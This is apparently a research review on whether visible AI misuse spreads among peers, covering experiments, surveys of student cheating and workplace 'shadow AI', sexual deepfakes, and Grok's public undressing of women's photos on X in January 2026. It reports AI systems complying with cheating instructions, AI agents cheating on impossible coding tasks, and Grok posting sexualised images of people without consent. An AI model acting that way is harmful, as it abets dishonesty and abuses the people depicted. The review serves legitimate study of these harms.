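The measures also differ. Toxicity scores depend on a comment's wording, and the request "put her in a bikini" contains no insult or swear word. Toxicity software could easily miss it, so a platform might become much more polite while misuse of its image tool continued. A comment box also publishes what people type, at least until a moderator steps in, whereas an AI tool can refuse a request, so the amount of misuse depends on how the tool responds as well as on how many people are willing to ask.

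## Experiments on peers and AI use

No published experiment appears to have randomly shown some people an example of AI misuse and then measured whether they misused a tool themselves or became more willing to. The closest study of people is a questionnaire planned in a conference abstract, *Generative AI and Opportunistic Use* (2026), which would ask 150 to 200 students how common they think opportunistic AI use is among their peers and whether they intend to do it too. The abstract has no results, and such a questionnaire can't show whether students are influenced by their peers or just assume their peers are like them.

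An experiment on coursework would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could pay people to write a short essay under a rule against AI, show half of them an earlier writer pasting the question into a chatbot, and count how many in each half did the same. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) reports a similar trial on teams of AI agents. After a scripted teammate admitted cheating, 66.2% cheated on impossible coding tasks, compared with 62.9% when the teammate stayed silent, though only some of the seven models responded to the admission. The trial provides no direct evidence about human users.

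Experiments on people have either studied permitted uses of AI or measured dishonesty without showing participants a peer's example.

### Parents who fear their child will fall behind

In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026) tested whether parents want an AI tool more when other teenagers have one. Their two main experiments included 1,992 parents of 13- to 18-year-olds. Most of the parents had already tried AI tools, as had their children.

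Each parent stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium chatbot subscription, worth $60, for their teenager's schoolwork. They answered four times, assuming that 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI tools. The researchers then drew a random sum of money for some of the parents. Those who had offered more than that sum received the subscription, and the others received the money. Parents do best by answering honestly, because if they exaggerate they may get a subscription when they would rather have the money, and if they understate they may miss a subscription they wanted.

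The rule is hard to follow. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues reported in the working-paper version of *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025) that only 49.9% of respondents passed a question about the rule and could continue. One in 100 participants received a prize.

In the first experiment, parents offered about $11 more when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did, an increase of more than 60%. Since they saw all four situations side by side, some may have raised their offers because they thought the rising percentages meant they should. To check this, the researchers showed another 186 parents only one situation each. The average offer was $17.98 at 20% and $26.02 at 80%, an increase of 45%. There was also a significant increase in a second check with 410 parents.

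Even $26 is less than half the subscription price. The result shows that parents valued the tool more when other teenagers used it, but not that 60% more of them would have bought it.

The researchers told all the parents that AI improves students' writing while they are using it. They also warned about half of them that high school students who had used AI for a semester later scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning without it. The warned parents came to believe that AI harms these skills, yet they offered about as much for the subscription as the others and responded just as strongly to other teenagers' use. However, 57% of the warned parents would have preferred that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the others.

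A stronger warning, which added a summary of a policy report on the risks, did lower the average offer in a later experiment. Parents who read it still offered more when more teenagers used AI.

### Pressure to keep up, or a sign of quality?

Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether parents pay more for a popular tool because they infer that it is good. They told some parents that 40% of teenagers in their state used AI and others that 80% did. The two groups rated the quality of AI about equally and were about equally likely to support a ban. If popularity had convinced parents that AI was good for their children, support for a ban should have been lower in the 80% group.

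Parents' explanations also suggest that they feared their children would fall behind. The researchers asked parents who favoured a ban but still let their child use AI why they did so. About 20% mentioned that children who don't use it would fall behind, the most common kind of answer. In another follow-up, most parents said they would not let their child use AI if the child's peers did not.

Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that the tests rule out learning about quality as an explanation. This is a little too strong, since the tests could have missed a small difference. More importantly, about 92% of the parents had already been exposed to AI tools, so they had less to learn from other people's choices. Someone who has never seen a tool undress a person in a photo could learn much more from one public example.

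Deutchman and colleagues found that people judged a behaviour more favourably when told that it was common, whereas the parents here did not become less inclined to ban AI. The two results are compatible, because a parent can think that using AI for homework is acceptable and still wish that nobody did it.

### From buying a chatbot to breaking a rule

The parents' experiment did not involve misuse, because a teenager can use a premium chatbot in ways that a school allows and parents broke no rule by wanting one.

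A follow-up with 202 parents came closer to coursework misuse by comparing Khanmigo, a tutoring program, with Photomath, an app that solves maths problems for the user. More parents favoured banning AI maths solvers like Photomath (56%) than structured tutoring (39%). But their offers for both products rose by similar amounts as other teenagers' use increased. People may therefore feel pressure to adopt a tool even when they would rather nobody had it, and a student who dislikes undisclosed AI essays could feel the same pressure to submit one.

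Unlike the parents, the student would face the risk of punishment and the discomfort of lying to a teacher. The experiment can't show how strong peer pressure would be if people had to weigh these deterrents. It is even less relevant to sexual deepfakes, because students don't get lower marks for refusing to make them.

People may also have adjusted to much of this pressure already. Students at one liberal arts college estimated that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, according to *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025). In the parents' experiment, the average offer rose by $1.83 for every 10-percentage-point increase in AI use. If parents shared the students' estimate, learning that the true share was 75% would raise their average offer by only about $2.

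### Less regret when everyone does it

People may avoid a shortcut partly because they expect to blame themselves if it goes wrong. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, examined whether the regret people expect to feel depends on what others do. They asked 245 people in the UK to imagine being a new consultant who must write a market analysis. The consultant can ask a senior analyst or an AI tool for help, and notices which option colleagues or a manager usually choose. The client then complains about the report. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much regret they would feel.

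The researchers randomly varied what the consultant had seen and done. Averages calculated from the published group results show the pattern:

| What the consultant used | Others usually ask the analyst | Others usually ask AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Senior analyst | 3.2 | 3.3 |

People expected more regret after using AI, but the increase was smaller when using it was normal. It made no significant difference whether the example came from the manager or from colleagues. In the earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu that inspired this one, a norm in favour of AI had a larger effect and even reversed people's preference for human advice.

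Participants in the study by Kornowicz and colleagues read what the consultant had chosen and rated their regret after a failure. They never decided whether to use AI, so the study did not measure their willingness to do so. The researchers excluded 71 of the 316 people who completed the study, most of them for failing questions about the story. This left groups of 22 to 36 people, which makes comparisons between the groups somewhat less reliable.

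If people expect to feel less regret when others have done the same thing, seeing others misuse AI could still make misuse more tempting. A student caught submitting a chatbot essay might feel less foolish if half the class had submitted one. But the consultant's only problem was a poor report, and regret over harming someone may not shrink in the same way. A man who has made a sexual image of a classmate could feel just as guilty whether or not his friends have done it too.

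### A trial on students' beliefs

An Australian trial, *Gaps in Generative AI Adoption* (Incekara-Hafalir and Li, 2025), covers willingness to use AI in a way closer to misuse. The researchers plan to survey 200 university students about their own AI use and how many of their peers they think use AI and approve of it. In a second stage, they would give a randomly chosen half of another 300 students accurate information about employers' demand for AI skills, then measure all 300 students' planned use of AI and moral acceptance of "shadow use", which usually means use people keep hidden. The registry entry, last updated in November 2025, contains no results.

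The second stage would not test peer influence even if it worked perfectly, because the information concerns employers. It does include a useful way to ask about misuse, called a list experiment. Participants see several statements and say only how many they agree with, so nobody has to reveal which ones. Some participants get a list with one extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with that statement.

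This privacy makes the estimates imprecise. The plan puts 75 students in each of four groups, which differ in the kind of list students receive and whether they see employer information. A rough calculation, assuming that students' counts vary by about one statement, suggests that the trial could easily miss a 30-point change in acceptance of shadow use. A similar experiment on peers' misuse would need many more people.

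### Cheating through a machine with nobody to copy

People may also cheat with AI when they have seen no one else do it. In die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, participants saw no examples from peers. Honesty still fell from about 95% when they reported the number themselves to about 15% when they set a machine's dial between accuracy and profit. Honesty was between these levels when they instructed the machine in other ways.

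The 15% figure may exaggerate the dial's effect on honesty. Only the most accurate of its seven settings counted as honest, so a person choosing at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. The main findings held, however, when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead.

In a second study, participants could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, regardless of how they could instruct it. The dial didn't attract more users, but those who used it cheated more. This suggests that an AI tool's design can affect how much people misuse it even if it doesn't affect how many people use it.

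The changes in honesty are also large compared with the effect of a bad example. Goerg and colleagues found that seeing someone cheat at dice raised cheating by about 20 percentage points, whereas the gap between reporting in person and using the dial was 80 points. The experiments defined cheating differently, so the comparison is rough, but a platform that hides misuse without changing a permissive tool may be neglecting the larger influence.

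### The missing refusal

People who ask another human to cheat may be refused. Köbis and colleagues had participants write instructions in ordinary language and passed them to human and machine agents. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die task. In a second task, where cheating meant underreporting income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models carried out about 60%.

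Explicit prohibitions also had an effect. The most effective was a sentence the researchers added to the end of the user's instructions, forbidding the specific lie. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

A human who refuses a request also lets the other person know that it is unacceptable. Someone who asks a friend to make a fake nude of a classmate may learn from the friend's reaction that other people would be appalled. If an AI tool complies, the user gets the picture without that reaction. Köbis and colleagues did not test whether refusals change people's later behaviour, but if they do, that would explain how a compliant tool could weaken an injunctive norm even in private.

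In the tax task, unlike the die task, participants asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but only slightly. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans to declare 85.0%.

A supplementary study came closer to testing the effect of visible misuse. Participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls, and they preferred dishonest agents. They were also more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A public feed of altered photos similarly shows people which tool will make such photos. Users who already want them might switch to that tool, which would increase misuse there without making anyone more willing to misuse AI.

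### Paying to punish people who use AI

Other people's disapproval may discourage misuse. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would give up their own money to punish AI users. In the first phase, workers counted emojis in five pictures and earned a bonus of up to £1. Some could press a button to see a language model's answer, which was always correct.

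In the second phase, 491 people from a representative UK sample each received 40p, which they could keep or spend on destroying workers' bonuses. Every penny spent removed 5p from a bonus, so 20p could eliminate a full one, but the spender gained nothing. Participants judged only workers who had answered all five questions correctly, and saw either how often a worker had used the model or only the worker's own report of it.

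| Answers taken from the model | Bonus destroyed when use was observed | Bonus destroyed when use was self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12% |
| 1 | 14% | 15% |
| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 25% | 24% |
| 4 | 30% | 28% |
| 5 | 36% | 32% |

Participants also destroyed about 10% of the bonuses of workers who had no access to the model, so AI use explains about 26 of the 36 percentage points destroyed for workers who relied on it completely. Even for those workers, half the participants destroyed no more than 20% of the bonus, and a smaller number of harsh punishers raised the average. Each participant judged every level of use, which may have encouraged them to scale their punishments to the amount of use.

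The workers had permission to use the model, so they were punished for succeeding easily rather than for misuse. People would probably punish cheats at least as harshly, though the experiment didn't test that. Outside the experiment, a classmate can often show contempt without giving up 20p, but might lose a friend by doing so.

Workers who said they had not used the model lost slightly more than workers whom participants could see had not used it. The gap was less than two percentage points but statistically significant, and Niszczota and Grützner attribute it to suspicion. Honest students may likewise get less credit for doing their own work if their classmates assume that everyone uses a chatbot.

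Participants who regularly used language models raised their punishment less than others did as the worker's use increased. If using AI makes people more lenient, disapproval could weaken as use spreads, which would contribute to a norm cascade. But people who were already lenient may be more likely to use AI.

### Seeing others and being seen

People who expect disapproval may use AI less when others can see them. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers relied less on AI when others could see them using it, even though this made their work worse. Giving them more information, meant to ease their worries about how evaluators would judge them, did not help. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) likewise found that concern about their image led people to use AI recommendations less and perform worse.

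In an experiment described in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants handed about 41% of their decisions to a language model when the other person couldn't tell they were using it, and they expected others to do the same.

All of this use was permitted, but visibility can have opposite effects depending on who sees whom. The parents wanted AI more when they believed other teenagers were using it, while the workers used it less when others could watch them. On a public bot account, users see other people's requests and expose their own, so the two effects may partly cancel out. Coursework lacks this balance because students hear from friends and surveys that AI use is widespread, but write their own essays where no classmate can see whether they are using a chatbot.

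## Surveys of students, workers and deepfake makers

Surveys can cover misuse itself, unlike the experiments on peers and AI use. Researchers have asked students whether they handed in a chatbot's work, employees whether they used tools their company doesn't allow, and adults whether they made sexual deepfakes. Some have also asked how common people think such misuse is. But people may lie about their own misuse, and they are often guessing about other people's. Even when answers are honest, people who misuse AI may report more misuse among their peers without having been influenced by them. They may resemble their peers, share their circumstances, or assume that others behave as they do.

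### What teenagers think happens at their school

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers in autumn 2025. 59% said students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, including 34% who said extremely or very often. 14% said it happened rarely or never, and 15% weren't sure.

The 59% figure measures what teenagers believe about AI cheating, not how many of them cheat. If 20 students in a school of 1,000 handed in a chatbot's homework every week, all 1,000 could truthfully say that AI cheating happens very often, although only 2% do it. There is also no rate of admitted cheating to compare with the belief. The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) points out that Pew didn't ask teenagers whether they themselves had used chatbots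 to write essays or other assignments.

Each teenager also had to decide what counts as cheating. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media, a group that studies young people and technology, told Education Week (2026) that students and teachers both struggle to say where appropriate use ends. A teenager who counts any AI help with a maths problem will see more cheating than one who counts only essays written entirely by AI.

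Among teenagers who had used chatbots for schoolwork, 76% thought cheating happened at least somewhat often. They made up 54% of the sample, and the figure for everyone else works out to about 39%. Projection could explain some of the gap, but chatbot users may also have friends who talk about their own cheating, or may be better at recognising chatbot-written text.

If most teenagers already believe, rightly or not, that AI cheating is routine, they learn little about how common it is from seeing one more classmate do it. They could still learn a method or that a particular teacher doesn't notice.

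### Sixty per cent and ninety per cent

A survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago covered any use of AI, not just cheating. About 60% said they used AI tools. According to KQED's *Is Everyone Using AI?*, 90% believed that the average student did.

Ling, Kale and Imas, who ran the survey, conclude in *Underreporting of AI use* (2024) that many students hid their own use to make a better impression. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* explains that every student who answered is also one of the peers, so the figures for students' own use and their peers' use should be about the same.

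That reasoning works if students estimated what percentage of their peers use AI, but not if they judged whether the average student uses it, which is how KQED describes the question. If 60% of students use AI and everybody knows it, all 338 could correctly say that the average student uses it. The two figures would then differ by 40 points without anyone lying.

Suppose, though, that students did put their peers' AI use at 90%. If they were right, a third of the users denied it in an anonymous survey. If the true figure was 60%, students overestimated by 30 points. To produce that gap, the visibility formula needs a weight of 6, meaning AI use is six times as noticeable as working without it. This is plausible on a campus, where students can see ChatGPT on a laptop in a lecture but are unlikely to notice someone who isn't using it.

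The researchers also asked 98 undergraduates about the gap. Most pointed to shame or a fear of seeming unable to do the work, and some said admitting to AI use was like admitting to being "lazy". One student thought instead that a small group of users "leads some students to assume most are using it." The answers are good evidence that AI use carries a stigma, but weaker evidence that students lied in the first survey, because students explaining why others hide their AI use are still guessing.

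*Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026) also asked students about their peers to estimate how many conceal their own use. This approach treats beliefs about peers as a more honest measure of behaviour than self-reports, whereas research on norms treats them as a possible cause of behaviour, and often as mistaken. Which view is right matters to anyone hoping to correct false beliefs, because publishing the true figure will reassure only students who had overestimated it.

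### How many cheats own up

A list experiment, like the one in the planned Australian trial, can measure concealment without relying on guesses about peers. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, ran one with 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. The basic list had four harmless statements, such as having received a top mark, and one group's list added a fifth about having used ChatGPT to cheat in assignments or tests.

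Students with the short list agreed with 1.82 statements on average, and those with the longer list agreed with 2.06. The difference implies that 23.7% had cheated with ChatGPT. When Nguyen and Goto asked the short-list group directly, only 9.6% admitted it. If both figures are right, about six in ten of the students who had cheated denied it.

That makes the Chicago researchers' explanation more believable, since it requires only a third of AI users to have hidden their use. But the Vietnamese students were hiding something more serious. Their university fails students in the subject for a first offence and can expel repeat offenders, whereas a student in Chicago could use AI without breaking any rule. The Vietnamese estimate is also imprecise, as the standard errors suggest that the share of all students hiding their cheating could be anywhere from almost none to 28%.

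The results for particular groups are even less certain. Nguyen and Goto estimate that 33% of women in their later years of study had cheated, 43 percentage points more than among newer women students. That implies an estimate of about minus 10% for the newer students, which is impossible and shows how much chance can distort this method in small groups. Nguyen and Goto suggest that older students may cheat more because they have had more time to see their peers do it. But they didn't ask about peers, so their survey can't test that idea.

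Students concealed much less about their future plans. When asked directly, 22.5% said they intended to cheat with ChatGPT, and the list experiment's estimate was 21.6%. This is mildly encouraging for research on willingness because it suggests that people may describe their plans more honestly than their past, perhaps because admitting to a plan feels less incriminating. But the list experiment's estimate is rough, so a fair number of students could have hidden their intentions too.

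### Do students who think their peers cheat do it more?

The clearest link between perceived peer behaviour and AI misconduct comes from a medical university in eastern China. Yang (2026), in *Generative AI-related academic misconduct among medical students*, analysed anonymous answers from 359 students in September 2026. In the previous academic year, 64 of them (17.8%) had submitted AI-generated work without the required disclosure or used AI to paraphrase or translate text to evade detection. Students also rated, on a five-point scale, the extent to which they thought their peers completed undisclosed AI work.

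A rise of one standard deviation in that rating was associated with 2.31 times the odds of misconduct (plausible range 1.52 to 3.50). For a student who would otherwise have a 15% chance of misconduct, that means about a 29% chance. Yang adjusted for sex, year of study, class rank, frequency of AI use and several attitudes.

The evidence that perceived peer behaviour is related to students' willingness to misuse AI was less firm than the evidence that it is related to what they do. Yang averaged two questions about whether students intended to submit AI work as their own or use AI to evade detection. In the main analysis, higher ratings of peer behaviour went with slightly higher intention, but the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). It was significant (p = 0.008) in a second analysis that accounted for answers being limited to a scale from 1 to 5.

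The adjustments also make the results harder to interpret. Yang adjusted for how readily students excused AI misuse and how much opportunity they saw for it. But a student may learn the excuse or notice the opportunity by watching a friend, in which case the adjustments would hide part of the friend's influence. They also can't remove bias from projection, or from unmeasured traits that lead students both to cheat and to choose friends who cheat.

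General dishonesty is one trait that could link students' answers about themselves and their classmates. Of the 64 students who reported AI misconduct, 37 had also cheated in conventional ways, such as sharing answers or fabricating data, compared with only 15 of the other 295. Students who cheat in several ways may well spend time with others who cheat. Candour could also link the answers, if students who admit their own cheating are more willing to speak badly of their classmates.

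Students' perceived risk of getting caught showed no clear relationship with misconduct after Yang adjusted for the other factors. This gives little support to the idea that students misuse AI because they see others go unpunished and think it is safe. But most students thought the risk was high (about 4.4 out of 5 on average), so the survey included few who felt safe.

### When comparing yourself with peers doesn't matter

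A larger survey in Vietnam appears to contradict Yang. Nguyen and Duong (2026), in *Perceived factors associated with self-reported AI-assisted academic cheating among undergraduate students*, surveyed 863 students at a university of science and technology. A score combining academic pressure, a crowded timetable and comparison with peers had almost no correlation (0.014) with how often students cheated with AI.

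However, Yang asked students what they thought their peers did, whereas Nguyen and Duong asked students to rate their agreement with statements about factors behind AI cheating, one of which was social comparison with peers. A student can agree that comparison drives people to cheat without having felt that pressure or having any friends who cheat. Comparison was also only one of three items in the score, so the workload questions could have masked any effect it had. Nguyen and Duong list peer norms among the things they did not examine.

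After the researchers adjusted for unclear rules, easy access to AI and other background factors, students with higher pressure scores cheated slightly less. The researchers warn against concluding that pressure protects students from temptation. The pressure score overlapped heavily with the score for rules and access, so the two are difficult to separate. All the factors together explained only about 5% of the variation in cheating.

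When students explain their own misuse of AI tools, they describe peers as a secondary influence. In *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education*, de Souza Santos, Destefanis and colleagues (2026) asked 116 software engineering students from several countries about times they had used language models in ways their course didn't allow. The students could select any number of factors that had made this misuse easier or more tempting.

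| What made misuse easier or more tempting | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Heavy workload or overlapping deadlines | 78% |
| Remote or online assignments | 60% |
| Little checking by instructors | 37% |
| Unclear or missing rules | 34% |
| Belief that nobody would detect it | 34% |
| Peer norms that encouraged it | 30% |

Some of the students who mentioned peers sounded afraid of falling behind. One guessed that at least 80% of the class used a language model, "so if I don't, then I am the dumb one". Another wrote, "If everyone is using it, I will most probably do it as well". One student described how such misuse became visible when classmates handed over assignments and then asked for help with debugging, and it was "immediately obvious" that they didn't understand the code.

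The survey doesn't show that workload matters more than twice as much as peers, because De Souza Santos and colleagues did not compare these students with others who had followed the rules and may have been just as overworked. The reasons also interact. A student with three deadlines in a week may turn to a chatbot because she has seen classmates do it without consequences. And people don't always recognise what influenced them, or may find a deadline less embarrassing to admit than copying their friends.

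We can't tell from these surveys how much misuse would disappear if students stopped seeing it. Researchers could get better evidence by asking students in October what they thought their peers did, then asking the same students in March what they had done since. They could also ask the students' friends directly about their own behavior. Even then, friends might behave alike because they were already similar.

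### Workers who break the rules and see others do it

Unlike most student surveys, some workplace surveys ask people both what they do and what they have seen others do. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, reports that 47% of employees had used AI at work in ways that could be considered inappropriate, and that 63% had seen or heard of colleagues doing so. It also reports that 56% had used AI tools without knowing whether they were allowed to, and that 57% had hidden their use or presented AI output as their own.

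Several employees can see the same colleague misuse AI, so the higher figure for colleagues doesn't mean that employees were lying or exaggerating. Suppose everyone has ten colleagues, 47% of whom misuse AI. If an employee had a one-in-five chance of learning about each misuser, 63% would know of at least one. Most workplace misuse would then go unseen by most colleagues, and employees might underestimate how common it is.

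The totals also don't show whether people who saw misuse were more likely to misuse AI themselves. Anywhere from 10% to 47% of employees could have both seen misuse and misused AI. If the two were unrelated, the figure would be about 30%. A higher figure would be the first sign of a link, but it would not prove influence, because colleagues share managers, deadlines and software.

Rules alone do not prevent misuse. Risky behaviour, such as uploading company information to public tools, was most common among employees whose organisation banned generative AI (67%), followed by those whose organisation had a policy to guide its use (56%) and those with no policy (33%). The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. The comparison doesn't show that bans encourage people to break them, because a ban turns ordinary use into a violation and organisations may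 introduce one after discovering a problem.

Nearly half of employees (48%) worried about being left behind if they did not use AI. The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that this pressure contributes to careless use, but the evidence they cite is a moderate correlation (0.31) between careless use and strain at work. Strain can come from a heavy workload, as it did for many of the software students, rather than from what colleagues are doing.

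### Newer figures, and what they count

Surveys from 2026 give very different estimates of "shadow AI", the use of AI tools that an employer hasn't approved. The software company PagerDuty (2026) surveyed 1,250 office workers at large organisations. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* describes a survey by the computer maker Lenovo, and Dynamic Business describes one by the research firm Gartner.

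| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PagerDuty | Office workers who had used AI for work | Tools they believed company policy did not allow | 66% |
| Lenovo, in HRD | 6,000 employees in organisations with at least 1,000 workers | AI use without oversight from the IT department | Up to a third |
| Gartner, in Dynamic Business | Employees with access to company AI, from a survey of 12,004 people | Personal AI tools used for work | 88% |

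Only PagerDuty's question clearly concerns misuse, because it asks about breaking a rule the worker knew or believed existed. Workers in Gartner's 88% may have had permission to use a personal tool. Companies that sell technology to employers also have a commercial interest in showing that employees' use of AI is out of control.

News reports can make misuse look even more common. According to a photo caption in Digital Today, PagerDuty found that 72% of office workers secretly use banned AI. The caption omits that the figure applied only to AI users at companies with at least 1,500 employees, so a worker who reads it would overestimate how common the practice is.

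PagerDuty also asked rule-breakers what had happened to them. More than half (53%) had received informal feedback or guidance, and 48% had faced formal consequences such as a warning. Only 28% had met with disapproval from coworkers, though in Japan the figure was 47%. If these answers are accurate, a colleague who saw what happened might conclude that breaking the rules risks trouble with the employer but is acceptable to most coworkers.

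Managers sometimes weaken an official AI policy by ignoring it themselves or supporting employees who break it. The Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports a survey in which three-quarters of employees who used unapproved tools had shared possibly sensitive information with them. Of these, 57% said their direct manager knew about and supported their use of such tools. According to Digital Today, 81% of the workers in PagerDuty's survey thought executives were held to different standards on AI.

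Workers have reasons both to hide and to exaggerate their AI use. About a third of the AI users PagerDuty surveyed said they would deliberately not tell their manager about their use, and some may have hidden it from the survey company too. The host of the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI* suggested that employees might exaggerate their use because employers now want to see it. Imas, a researcher on the Chicago student survey, agreed that the setting matters. Exaggeration seems more likely for approved tools than for banned ones, but employees could also exaggerate their use of banned tools if they see bypassing the IT department as a sign of initiative.

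### How many people make sexual deepfakes

Estimates for sexual deepfakes are rarer. Flynn and colleagues cite a survey that some of them conducted, which covered 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Around 8% admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share a digitally altered sexual image of someone else, and over 14% said someone had done this to them. Men admitted to it more often than women, and younger people more often than older ones.

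The researchers ran the survey in 2019, years before AI image generators were widely available, and "digitally altered" includes images edited by hand in photo-editing software. The 8% also includes people who shared or threatened to share an image that someone else had made. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many people have used an AI tool to make such an image.

Concealment probably pushes the figure down, since admitting to sexual abuse is surely harder than admitting that a chatbot wrote your essay. Random or joking answers could push it up, because when a behaviour is rare, a few of them can make up a large share of the apparent admissions. Careless answering is a problem in anonymous surveys. Yang discarded 62 of 421 submissions (15%) because students had rushed, failed an attention check or given the same answer throughout.

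### Showing off, joking and the company men keep

When people explain why they shared sexual images without consent, they often mention friends or an audience. Flynn and colleagues cite American research in which people said they had shared unaltered images with a friend "for fun" or posted them "for the upvotes". Some of the deepfake makers they interviewed similarly described impressing friends or entertaining people at a party.

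Flynn and colleagues interpret these stories using male peer support theory, which holds that some men abuse women partly because their friends make it seem normal and justified. Friends can do this by giving advice on how to abuse, by pressuring a man who holds back, or just by having a history of abuse themselves. Much of this happens in ordinary settings such as bars and sports clubs. The theory implies that a few close friends could influence a man more than thousands of strangers' posts.

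The interviews fit the theory but can't test it. Flynn and colleagues did not interview men who refused to join in when their friends made deepfakes, so the interviews can't show how often such friends fail to persuade anyone. People who explain their own abuse also have a reason to blame the group, because joking with friends sounds better than wanting to humiliate somebody.

The sample is also unusual. A recruitment company found the interviewees among people who had agreed to take part in research, and they had to be willing to discuss the abuse over Zoom. All were adults, with an average age of 37. Their motives may differ from those of a 15-year-old who makes a fake of a classmate and has an audience of friends at school every day.

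Personality may also explain some of the link between friends. Flynn and colleagues cite research in which people with more psychopathic traits judged making sexual deepfakes more leniently and were more inclined to do it. If such people befriend each other, a group of deepfake makers could form without anyone persuading anyone else.

People can find nudifier websites through searches and advertisements as well as through friends, and Flynn and colleagues call for regulation of both searches and advertisements. A survey that asked makers where they first came across the tool, and whether they already wanted such an image by then, would reveal more about the influence of visible misuse than another list of motives. It would help separate people who searched for a nudifier because they already wanted an image from those who may have got the idea from a friend's picture.

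### Making a deepfake and looking for one

Most people disapprove of sexual deepfakes, but they don't disapprove equally of everyone involved. Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 Americans to imagine that someone had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. The 18 scenarios differed in who made the video (a partner or a stranger), what it showed the participant doing (performing a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something) and the maker's motive (to harm the participant, to entertain or to get sexual pleasure). Each participant read three scenarios and rated how acceptable it would be to make, share or seek out the video.

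Participants strongly opposed making deepfake videos, especially sexual ones, and objected even more to sharing them. Some were more tolerant of people who sought them out. According to Flynn and colleagues, those who found making a video acceptable most often said it did little harm.

Participants imagined themselves as the victim, which probably made them stricter than they would be about a video of a stranger. Brigham and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had made a deepfake, what they thought other people approved of, or whether they would join in after seeing others do it. The survey therefore measures personal disapproval rather than an injunctive norm, and a man could still expect his friends to laugh at a deepfake that they all privately object to.

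The tolerance for looking could affect how misuse spreads. A man who would never make a sexual deepfake might search for one without feeling that he has done much wrong. He would then see which tools other people use, how many people use them and how viewers respond, and he would add to the audience that rewards the maker. The survey can't show whether people like him go on to make such images. But because people disapprove only mildly of looking, many could get their first close view of a practice they would condemn if asked.

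## The Grok undressing trend on X

In early January 2026, X users could see sexual deepfakes just by reading the replies under women's photos, where Grok's public account was altering the pictures at users' request. People usually have to search for such images. By the lowest estimate, the account posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The episode is the largest well-documented case of AI misuse in public view, but so much changed on X within three weeks that it is hard to tell how many people joined in because they had seen others do it.

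### One act instead of four

According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), making and spreading a sexual deepfake used to take four steps. The maker found a tool (such as a nudifier website), uploaded a photo of the victim, generated the image in private, and then posted it somewhere else. Each step took some effort, and a maker who had second thoughts after generating the image could keep it private. On X, a user replies to a photo, tags Grok and types a request, and the bot posts the result in the same thread, so requesting the image also publishes it.

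People mostly tagged Grok under someone else's post. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter of them asked for an image. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were under another person's post. These figures cover every use, including harmless questions. But when a user asked Grok to undress someone, the victim was likely to see the result. In Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*, Riana Pfefferkorn points out that a user can guarantee this by tagging Grok in the victim's replies.

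AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) explains that Grok's pictures on X were public by default, whereas people who use a standalone chatbot can choose whether to share what they make. Every successful request therefore gave other people an example to follow, even if the user didn't want an audience. Until New Year's Day, anyone could also browse Grok's pictures in a Media tab on its profile.

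### From a new feature to a ban

According to Digital Camera World, an investigative report revealed in May 2025 that Grok was complying with requests to undress people in pictures and posting the results publicly, and Grok then began to refuse. By December it was complying again, and AI Forensics reports that requests increased during the month.

Most of the dates below come from AI Forensics and from Harrison Dupré's *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (2026). The account of Musk's New Year's Eve posts comes from Conger, Freedman and Thompson's *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), and the date the Media tab disappeared comes from esports.gg's *How "Hey Grok" turned X's AI into a sexualized free-for-all*.

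| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 December | Musk announces a feature that lets users edit pictures on X with Grok, including other people's pictures without their permission |
| 28–31 December | Requests to undress women and girls take off |
| 31 December | Musk shares a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it |
| 1 January | The Media tab disappears from Grok's profile |
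| 2 January | Musk responds to the trend with a laughing emoji; French authorities open an investigation; India gives X 72 hours to report on its countermeasures |
| 3 January | Musk says that people who make illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as people who upload it |
| 8–9 January | X limits the bot's image tools to paying users; the European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026 |
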